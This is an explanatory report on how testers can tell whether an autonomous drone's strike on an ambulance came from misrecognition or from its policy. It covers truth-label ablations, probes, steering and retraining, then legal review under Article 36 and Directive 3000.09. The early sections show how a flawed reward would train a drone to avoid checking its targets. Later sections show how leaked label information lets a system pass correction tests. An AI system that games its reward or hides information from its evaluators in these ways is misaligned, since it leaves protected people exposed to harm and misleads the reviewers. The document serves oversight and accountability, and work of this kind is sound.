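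Suppose a second pass would show for certain whether the vehicle in the dust is an ambulance, but costs k points in time and fuel. With p = 0.6, R = 1 and c = 1, the drone's options are worth:

```
fire at once:                          0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
second pass, fire only if it's a truck:  0.6 − k
```

The second pass scores higher than firing at once only if k is below 0.4. If k is 0.5, the drone scores 0.1 with a second pass and 0.2 by firing at once. If c is 9 and k is still 0.5, firing at once scores −3, holding fire scores 0, and the second pass still scores 0.1, which makes it the best choice. A low penalty for hitting protected targets therefore also reduces the incentive to identify them.

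The incentive is worse if the penalty depends on what the system has recorded. Suppose developers deduct points only when the drone fires at a vehicle it has labelled "ambulance", and count every other destroyed vehicle as a success. Firing at once then earns 1 point. Making a second pass first earns only 0.6 on average, even if the pass itself loses no points, because the drone has to spare the ambulances it identifies. Training with this reward would favour a policy that avoids checking what a vehicle is before firing.

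Truth labels can hide the policy's failure to make a second pass. If the policy receives the label "ambulance" without making that pass, it holds fire. When it attacks the ambulance in the own-perception run, testers blame the classifier, so the policy again looks better than it is.

Testers can prevent this by withholding the true label until the drone's own sensors have collected enough evidence to support it. A drone that never makes the second pass then never receives the label, and it still attacks in the test. VeteranAD's design shows that a plan can direct perception, but Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test whether a system would avoid an informative view. Testers can look for this behaviour in a weapon by counting the attacks in which the drone had time for a second pass but fired without making one.

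## Tests for systems that have no separate classifier

A drone whose policy works directly from image features has no label for testers to replace. Testers can still investigate why it fires by controlling what its camera sees, reading and altering its network's internal activity, or retraining it with a different reward. These procedures take more work than substituting a label, and most of them need the developer's help. No single procedure rules out every explanation for why the drone fired, so a team will usually need more than one.

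### Scenes where the protected object is unmistakable

The simplest procedure is to test the drone in conditions that make misrecognition implausible. Testers place an ambulance close to the drone, in daylight, side-on and with its red crosses in full view, and see whether the drone still fires. Nguyen and colleagues relied only on easy conditions to rule out perception errors. A weapons team should also check that the drone can recognize the ambulance, because the network may fail to recognize what a person can see clearly.

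If a drone has no separate classifier, its behaviour in other scenes can show whether it distinguishes ambulances from military trucks. Suppose a drone with orders to destroy military trucks meets 100 ambulances and 100 trucks on an open road, all at 80 metres. It spares 97 of the ambulances and destroys 98 of the trucks, so it can tell them apart at that distance. Testers then park one of the ambulances across the only entrance to a tunnel that hides a missile launcher, keeping the distance, angle and light the same, and order the drone to destroy the launcher. If the drone destroys the ambulance in 60 of 100 runs, misrecognition is an unlikely explanation.

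But the background has also changed, and a network trained on ambulances in streets might not recognise one at a tunnel entrance. The team can test this by keeping the tunnel and the ambulance but restoring the original orders. If the strikes stop, the background did not cause them.

If a drone destroys ambulances as often as trucks on the open road, it fails the check. The team can then train a separate classifier on the same camera images to learn whether they contain enough information to tell the vehicles apart. If the classifier succeeds, they do, and the drone's network either lost that information or did not use it. Tests in clear scenes do not measure how often the drone would mistake an ambulance for a truck in dust or at dusk.

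### Paired scenes that differ only in status

Testers can also build two copies of a scene that differ only in whether the target is protected. An army van might have red crosses in one copy and none in the other, with the same position, speed, light and random seed. The crosses changed the drone's decision if it spares the marked van and fires on the unmarked one, but not if it fires on both. In the second case, the pair alone cannot show whether the network failed to detect the crosses or detected them but did not use them in its decision, so the van should be as easy to see as the ambulance in the previous test.

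Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction. They tested four robot policies that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. With the usual instructions, the policies succeeded in at least 98% of trials on a set of simulated tasks that involved picking up objects. When the instruction named a different object that was visible and within reach, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

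Each training scene usually came with only one task, so a policy could succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction. Similarly, a drone could learn to fire at any vehicle that stops at a checkpoint if every such vehicle in its training was a lawful target.

Paired scenes can mislead when the edit changes more than the testers intended. Adding red crosses to a scene also adds red paint, and a drone might respond to the colour rather than the symbol. Testers could check for this with a further pair that has red squares of the same size in place of the crosses. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed one object at a time from 210 street images and ran a driving model, Alpamayo 1, on the 3,062 resulting pairs. They filled each gap with realistic background, because the model might have reacted to a black box or a blur. Even so, removing larger objects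 tended to change the planned path more, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

Their results also show why each pair needs to be repeated. They ranked the objects in each scene by influence using three random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank every time. Of those in the top three, 39.7% stayed there.

Editing a scene can also make it unlike those in training. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly removed surrounding vehicles from simulated traffic. The driving policies did worse, even though fewer vehicles should have made driving easier. They conclude that the policies partly relied on other vehicles in ways unrelated to safe driving. If a weapons team removes an ambulance's escort along with its markings, the drone's behaviour could therefore change for reasons unrelated to protected status.

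### Reading protected status inside the network

If a drone fires on both vans, testers can look for the difference inside its network. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. The usual kind is linear:

```
score = w·h + b
probability that the target is protected = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces at a given moment. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b.

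To build a probe, the team runs the drone through many scenes where the team knows each target's status, and records h at regular intervals until the drone fires or leaves. The team trains the probe on some scenes and tests it on others with different vehicles and places. It then applies the probe to the runs that contained violations and checks whether the probe could decode "protected" from h while the drone still had time to hold fire.

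A network may represent something correctly but too late. Jeon and colleagues trained probes to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In simulated near-collisions, the driving policies often did not represent the dangerous vehicle's movement early enough to help with planning.

A probe may learn to do the task by itself, so its results need a baseline. Jeon and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and counted only the improvement over that baseline as evidence of what the network had added. A probe may also learn to detect streets if every ambulance in the training scenes is on a city street. Training on pairs of scenes with the same background prevents this.

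A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. In the two policies Jiang and colleagues examined, probes could identify the newly named object almost perfectly, but both policies usually sent the robot to the old one. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet one policy that was told not to do a task did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

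Where the probe is placed partly explains such results. Jiang and colleagues read the object's name from the part of the network that represents the instruction, where one would expect to find it. A probe on a drone's early image layers may likewise detect red crosses even if that information does not influence the later layers that control firing. Probes close to the output are more relevant, but even there the policy may not use the information they detect. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

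### Changing the representation to test its use

To find out whether the policy uses the information, testers have to change it and see whether the action changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the two operations as probing, which measures a concept along a direction in the network's activity, and steering, which moves the activity along that direction. With the probe above, steering means replacing h with h′:

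```
h′ = h + αw
new score = old score + α(w·w)
```

Suppose the score for an ambulance is −2, which the probe converts to a 12% probability that the target is protected. If w·w is 8, setting α to 0.5 raises the score by 4, to +2, or 88%. The network then continues from the altered activity, and testers record whether the drone fires.

If the drone now holds fire, the violation probably came from its representation of the ambulance, just as a violation that disappears under truth labels probably came from misrecognition. If the probe read "protected" from the start and the drone fired anyway, the team can raise and lower the score. If the decision never changes, the policy probably does not use the information in that form. The team should repeat each test with random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might stop an attack.

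Jeon and colleagues made this kind of change in driving policies. When they corrected the network's wrong predictions about another vehicle, the car's planned path became safer. They used a second probe to read that plan from inside the network, and did not measure how the car actually drove. A weapons team should instead count actual weapon releases. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) also manipulated learned concepts in driving models and found that the models' predictions often relied on correlations that may not be causal.

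Grant and colleagues measured the effect on a real robot arm. They recorded the policy's activity during one task and inserted it while the arm was instructed to do another. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size made it switch in 1 of 48 trials.

This shows that the inserted activity controlled the arm, but the activity contained far more than the goal. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the object's recorded position in all 50 trials. A team that inserts activity from a run in which the drone spared an ambulance could similarly transfer a left turn instead of the ambulance's protected status, so the drone would hold fire for the wrong reason.

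Narrower edits give clearer results. In four of the five robot policies, Grant and colleagues restored the correct goal without an instruction by editing only the positions where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not restore it.

If altering a feature inside a policy doesn't change its behavior, that is weak evidence that the policy ignores the information. Grant and colleagues removed a single feature linked to a concept in one policy, and its success rate stayed at 93%. They suggest that networks store concepts redundantly across several features. If so, a drone might still get an ambulance's status from a copy that the testers did not alter.

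### Retraining with a different penalty

Even if steering shows that the error came from the representation, a low penalty for hitting ambulances may have shaped that representation, as in the reward-threshold example. Developers can test for this by training several copies of the system with different penalties for destroying a protected target. They keep the camera, training images, network design and the rest of the reward the same, and run every copy on the same test scenes.

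In this invented example, the drone displays a label for each vehicle, and the test contains 1,000 ambulances and 1,000 military trucks. The penalty is relative to a reward of 1 for destroying a truck. Each row averages five copies, because training the same design twice gives slightly different networks.

| Penalty | Ambulances labelled as targets | Trucks labelled as targets | Accuracy of a probe for vehicle type |
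|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 | 990 | 92% |
| 1 | 100 | 940 | 92% |
| 4 | 40 | 820 | 91% |
| 9 | 20 | 700 | 92% |

Apparent misrecognition of ambulances falls from 200 to 20 while the sensor and data stay fixed, so the objective was part of the cause. The drone also labels 290 fewer trucks as targets, and a probe trained separately on each copy distinguishes the vehicles about equally well at every penalty. The higher penalty therefore raised the amount of evidence needed for the network to label a vehicle a target, without improving the network's information about the vehicles.

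If the probe's accuracy had risen from 92% to 98% and the drone had still labelled 990 trucks as targets, the higher penalty would have trained the network to keep details it had previously discarded. If the number of mislabelled ambulances had stayed near 200 at every penalty, the camera or the training images would be more likely causes. The 20 errors that remain at a penalty of 9 could come from any of these sources.

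For a drone that displays no label, the team can count strikes on ambulances in scenes where the mission gives no other reason to attack them. A probe cannot replace the label, because training it to be accurate gives it its own threshold, so its output would not show a change in the drone's threshold.

Retraining produces new systems, so it tests the training method rather than the particular network in the weapon. A very high penalty can also teach the drone never to fire. If the table had no column for trucks, this would look like perfect recognition of ambulances.

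In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with different weights on getting the human-readable labels right, which is a precedent for varying one term of the training objective. Heavier weights generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it. At the heaviest weights, leakage sometimes rose again, and some models failed to learn the main task. A weapons team should therefore try several penalties, because comparing only two could miss such a rise.

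### Comparing two decision stages

Parisini and colleagues also developed a test for leakage in systems that pass labels from a recognition stage to a decision stage. Developers take the decision stage from the jointly trained system and give it true labels. They then train another decision stage of the same design on true labels from the start, and compare the two:

```
gap = accuracy of the stage trained on true labels
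      − accuracy of the jointly trained stage,
      with both stages receiving true labels
```

The comparison stage is necessary because the true labels may not contain enough information for the task. If both stages reach only 70%, the labels are incomplete or the design is too simple. If the comparison stage reaches 95% but the jointly trained stage reaches only 70%, the jointly trained stage has learned to depend on something the true labels do not contain.

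Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this gap. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted every label correctly and, using those labels, got every final answer right. With true labels, one had a gap of zero and the other a gap of 67 percentage points. The model with the large gap had learned to encode extra information in the exact values of its labels, and replacing them with the true labels removed that information.

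They conclude that poor performance after correction proves leakage, but good performance does not rule it out. Before treating poor performance as proof, a weapons team should train the comparison stage several times to make sure the gap does not come from a training failure.

Some models receive random label corrections during training so that they respond well to corrections later. Parisini and colleagues found that such a model can learn to attach extra information to whichever version of a label a correction would select. The model then responds well to corrections even though the extra information still leaks through the labels. A drone trained this way could pass a perfect-perception test that supplies true labels while its policy still relied on unlabelled information.

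They therefore propose measuring leakage directly, as the extra information that the system's own label gives about the correct final answer:

```
leakage = max(0, [I(system's label; answer) − I(true label; answer)]
                  / H(answer))
```

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the true label "vehicle" removes 20% of the uncertainty about whether firing is lawful, but the system's numerical score for "vehicle" removes 60%. The leakage is 0.4, so the score contains information about lawfulness that the true label does not. Across eight datasets, leakage averaged over all labels correlated with the gap at between 0.49 and 0.84. Measuring leakage requires no retraining, but the team must have logged the exact scores, not only the displayed words.

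### Limiting leakage during training

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage by adding a penalty to the training objective. If X is the image, Z the network's internal features, C the labels and Y the final answer, training maximises:

```
I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C)
```

The first two terms reward labels that follow from the features and help predict the answer. The last term penalises every other image detail the labels carry, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

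On bird photographs, the penalty lowered one leakage score for a jointly trained model from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised the model's accuracy at identifying species from 70.8% to about 72.7%. Accuracy also improved steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of labels, whereas the model without the penalty got worse partway through.

It is doubtful how much leakage the method removed. Parisini and colleagues found this score unreliable because it is well above zero even for models that, by their definition, cannot leak. Galliamov and colleagues' results show the same problem, since a model with strict yes-or-no labels, trained separately from its decision stage, scored 3.77, worse than the jointly trained model with the penalty. The steady improvement after corrections is encouraging but does not rule out leakage.

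### Designing a weapon that testers can examine

Most of these procedures are easier if developers plan for them before training. The most useful step is to build a real label interface, through which the policy receives all its information about what an object is. Parisini and colleagues' results suggest that strict yes-or-no labels leave little room for hidden information, especially if developers train the recognition stage separately. Numerical scores leave more room, and long lists of numbers leave even more.

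The labels must also be sufficient for the task. Parisini and colleagues recommend training a decision stage on true labels alone before building the full system. If even a complex decision stage performs poorly, a necessary label is missing, such as one for surrender. When Parisini and colleagues removed labels, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared.

Training with corrected labels also helps, because the policy learns to respond to true labels before the test. Developers should correct random subsets of the labels as well as the full set, since Verghese and colleagues showed that partial corrections can do harm. They should also measure leakage directly, because training with corrected labels can hide it.

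Finally, the weapon has to record what happens inside it. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook calls this cognitive instrumentation and recommends building in tools that log sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision. These records can help testers distinguish between coding errors, unsuitable algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. The guidebook also recommends a test interface that can alter the system's inputs, internal state and outputs, which steering would require.

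The guidebook warns about added complexity, engineering costs and overwhelming amounts of data. The amount of data depends on what developers record. Suppose a network has 30 layers, each summarising the scene in 4,096 two-byte numbers, 20 times a second. Recording every layer takes about 3 gigabytes for a ten-minute mission. If each layer instead produces 4,096 numbers for each of 200 image patches, the total is about 590 gigabytes. Developers therefore need to decide early which layers and moments testers will need.

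The guidebook says that resources for cognitive instrumentation "are lacking" and refers readers to a paper on explainable AI. It also cautions that recording an AI component's internal activity may not be enough to make the component understandable.

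## What a result supports in a weapons review

Knowing why a drone attacked an ambulance helps its developers repair it, but other people decide whether a military may use the drone. Government test teams need the test result to check the developers' explanation of a failure and to choose what to test next. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon need it because the cause of a violation affects which restrictions on the weapon's use would prevent another.

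### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The article prescribes no test method and does not require the state to publish its findings. In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross bases the review on the normal use that the state expects when it conducts the review.

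A weapon may be lawful in some conditions and unlawful in others, so lawyers can recommend approval with restrictions. Suppose a drone commits most of its violations at dusk. If truth labels prevent them, the lawyers could recommend limiting the drone to daylight, provided further tests show that its classifier is reliable then. If the violations persist with truth labels, and happen mainly when an ambulance blocks the route to a target, a daylight limit is unlikely to help. The lawyers would need a changed policy or a separate mechanism that blocks attacks on protected objects.

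Article 36 covers every new weapon, whether or not the state calls it autonomous. States define autonomy differently. British doctrine from 2022, which Lundgren and Wood cite, defines it more narrowly than the US does and states that the United Kingdom has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any. A new British armed drone outside that definition would still need a legal review.

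### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs its development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, but no official statement appears to confirm that it still applies.

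Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if its revision compressed testing. Shorter schedules would make it harder to complete tests like the ablation, which needs several runs of every scenario.

The directive requires realistic testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. After initial operational testing, testers must check that any later software change has not weakened critical safety features. They must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, so a team could rerun the ablation after each change.

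Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some categories are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. Two of the officials' checks bear closely on the ablation:

- Before development, they must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. The directive names target selection and engagement logic as part of this check, and a persisting violation may reveal a fault in that logic.
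- Before fielding, they must verify that tests have shown that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The ablation helps developers find which part to reprogram.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or a separate requirement for legal reviews, which must address the law of war.

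The directive does not require testers to separate misrecognition from policy-level violations. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An attack on an ambulance can meet this definition whether the drone mistook the ambulance for a truck or ignored a correct label. But because the definition depends on intent, if a commander ordered a drone to destroy every vehicle on a road, someone could argue that a strike on an ambulance there was intended. This is another reason to write the prohibition separately from the orders.

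The directive also sets no maximum rate. It calls for reducing the probability of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns a senior official to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is looser than the US directive but covers more countries and systems. According to the Department of Defense, 58 nations had endorsed it by September 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, but not Russia, China or India. It applies to military AI in general and calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Unlike the directive, it is a political commitment and does not require named officials to approve a weapon before development and fielding. It also does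 not specify how testers should establish the cause of a failure.

### Stage-by-stage tests and ideal inputs

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives more practical advice, mainly to independent government test teams. It recommends testing each stage from observation to action and warns that tests with only ideal component inputs overestimate what the whole system can do. A truth-label run gives the policy an ideal input, so this warning might seem to apply to it.

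The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern different conclusions. In the invented example of 400 scenarios, the drone committed violations in 12% with its own perception and 2.5% with truth labels. The comparison supports the diagnosis that correct labels lower the violation rate by 9.5 percentage points in these scenarios. A developer who presented 2.5% as the drone's violation rate would make the mistake that the warning describes, because the drone will not receive truth labels in service.

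The 12% is also not a forecast of how often the drone will harm protected people, because the 400 scenarios are not a sample of its expected missions. To estimate that rate, the team needs to test the drone with its own perception in conditions that match those missions, including trials with real hardware.

The guidebook makes a related distinction between an AI component's performance and the effectiveness of the complete system on a mission. A truth-label result is evidence about one component, the policy. A reviewer can use it to judge whether a planned repair addresses the right fault, but needs other evidence to show that the repaired weapon works.

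### Four outcomes and the claims they support

The table covers the four possible outcomes of a single scenario. It applies only if the set-up is valid and repeated runs have ruled out chance.

| Own perception | Truth labels | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | A wrong class was not the whole cause. If the logs also rule out late labels, tracking errors, aiming errors and missing information, the fault is in the policy. | The classifier made no mistake. |
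| Violation | No violation | The classifier's output was necessary for this violation. | The policy is sound. |
| No violation | Violation | The policy can attack this target when given the correct label. | The weapon will attack this target in service with its present classifier. |
| No violation | No violation | The drone spared this target with both sets of labels. | The weapon rarely attacks protected targets. |

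If a violation occurs only in the truth-label run, reviewers should be wary of a planned classifier upgrade, because it could cause the same attack in service. For a jointly trained system, the claims in the table also need evidence from the swapped-label run that the policy uses the labels.

A full test normally produces all four outcomes, so a reviewer should base each claim on the count for the relevant outcome and not use one outcome to describe the whole weapon. In the invented example, the 42 violations that disappeared with truth labels do not offset the 6 that persisted.

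### A clean result presented as proof of compliance

Suppose a developer reports that its drone committed no violations in 400 runs with perfect perception, and concludes that the drone complies with the law of war. The developer leaves out the runs in which the drone relied on its own perception and attacked 42 protected targets.

The legal review covers the weapon as the military expects to use it, with its own sensors and classifier. Even for the policy alone, 400 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.75%.

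The developer's conclusion also goes beyond what the test measured, because the violation count leaves out proportionality. The developer could defend a much narrower statement: "With correct class labels, the drone attacked no protected target in these 400 scenarios." The developer should report the result from tests with the drone's own perception beside it.

### Sensor errors as an excuse

A result can also be misused in the opposite way. If truth labels prevent most violations, a developer or commander may call the attacks a sensor problem and ignore the decisions people made that led to them.

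This diagnosis may be wrong, because the attacks may result from a low confidence threshold or a low penalty for hitting ambulances, both of which people chose.

Even when the diagnosis is right, a misrecognition rate known in advance is itself a reason not to deploy the weapon. Suppose tests show that at dusk the classifier labels 8 in every 100 ambulances as military trucks, and that the drone attacks everything with that label. If the planned missions would take it past 25 ambulances at dusk, the expected number of attacks on ambulances is:

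```
25 × 0.08 = 2
```

An official who has this estimate and approves the missions is accepting about two such attacks, even though nobody can predict which ambulances the drone will hit. Article 57 of the treaty requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are lawful. The official could restrict the drone to daylight, require a person to confirm each target at dusk, or refuse to field it. An official who knows the error rate has a much weaker excuse than an operator who knew nothing of it and may have reasonably trusted the drone's label.

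The ethical principles in the Department of Defense's directive make personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, so their responsibility begins before a weapon fires. The NTSB likewise listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash, even though the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian.

A known error rate does not automatically rule a weapon out. Human soldiers also misidentify targets, and a weapon that made fewer such mistakes than the available alternatives could reduce harm. The directive also accepts some risk, stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". But anyone who relies on this argument has to give the measured error rate, compare it with that of an alternative under the same conditions, and explain why a restriction would not lower the weapon's rate further, rather than just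 call the attacks a sensor problem.

### What the test report must contain

A reader cannot judge an ablation from the persisting share alone. The table lists what else the report needs to include, with sample entries for the invented drone test.

| Item | Sample entry | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut point | True class inserted after the tracker; missed objects, positions and delays unchanged | To know which errors the truth labels removed |
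| Label scheme | Class and legal status stored separately; "unresolved" permitted; two lawyers agreed on all 400 scenarios | To see what counted as a protected target and whether the policy could receive that information |
| Scenario source | 400 scenarios written to set the mission against the rule, half of them at dusk; not a sample of expected missions | To avoid reading the violation rate as a forecast |
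| Control runs | Unchanged repeats produced 5 new violations; pass-through runs differed no more than repeats; swapped labels changed which vehicles the drone attacked | To check that the labels, and not chance or a software fault, caused the difference |
| Counts | 6 violations in both runs, 42 only with own perception, 4 only with truth labels, 348 scenarios with none; of the 6, 5 policy-level and 1 unresolved | To recalculate the results and see how many cases support each diagnosis |
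| Training method | Classifier trained first and then fixed; policy trained on its output; full reward attached | To judge whether perception and policy are separate enough for the test |
| Match with the field | Classifier error rates on real and simulated images at the same distances and light levels | To judge whether the simulated mistakes resemble real ones |

The last item needs the most outside evidence. As the Department of Defense's guidebook explains, US rules require developers and testers to verify and validate any simulation that supports a departmental decision, and the department must accredit it for a specific intended use. A simulator good enough to test flight control may still draw ambulances too poorly to test recognition, so its accreditation for flight control would be little help here.

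Suppose the classifier mislabels 21% of ambulances in simulated dusk scenes, but only 9% when a team flies the unarmed drone over real vehicles in matching conditions. The simulator then produces too much misrecognition, and the share of violations that truth labels prevent is probably too high as well. The 6 violations that persist with truth labels would still need an explanation, since better images would not change those labels.

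The directive requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel" and open to audit by them, but does not require the military to publish test results. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. Secrecy may be justified for a sensor's exact range or a classifier's known weaknesses, since an enemy could exploit them. Government testers and reviewing lawyers still need the full test report, including the logs behind each persisting violation, because they cannot check a developer's diagnosis from a summary.
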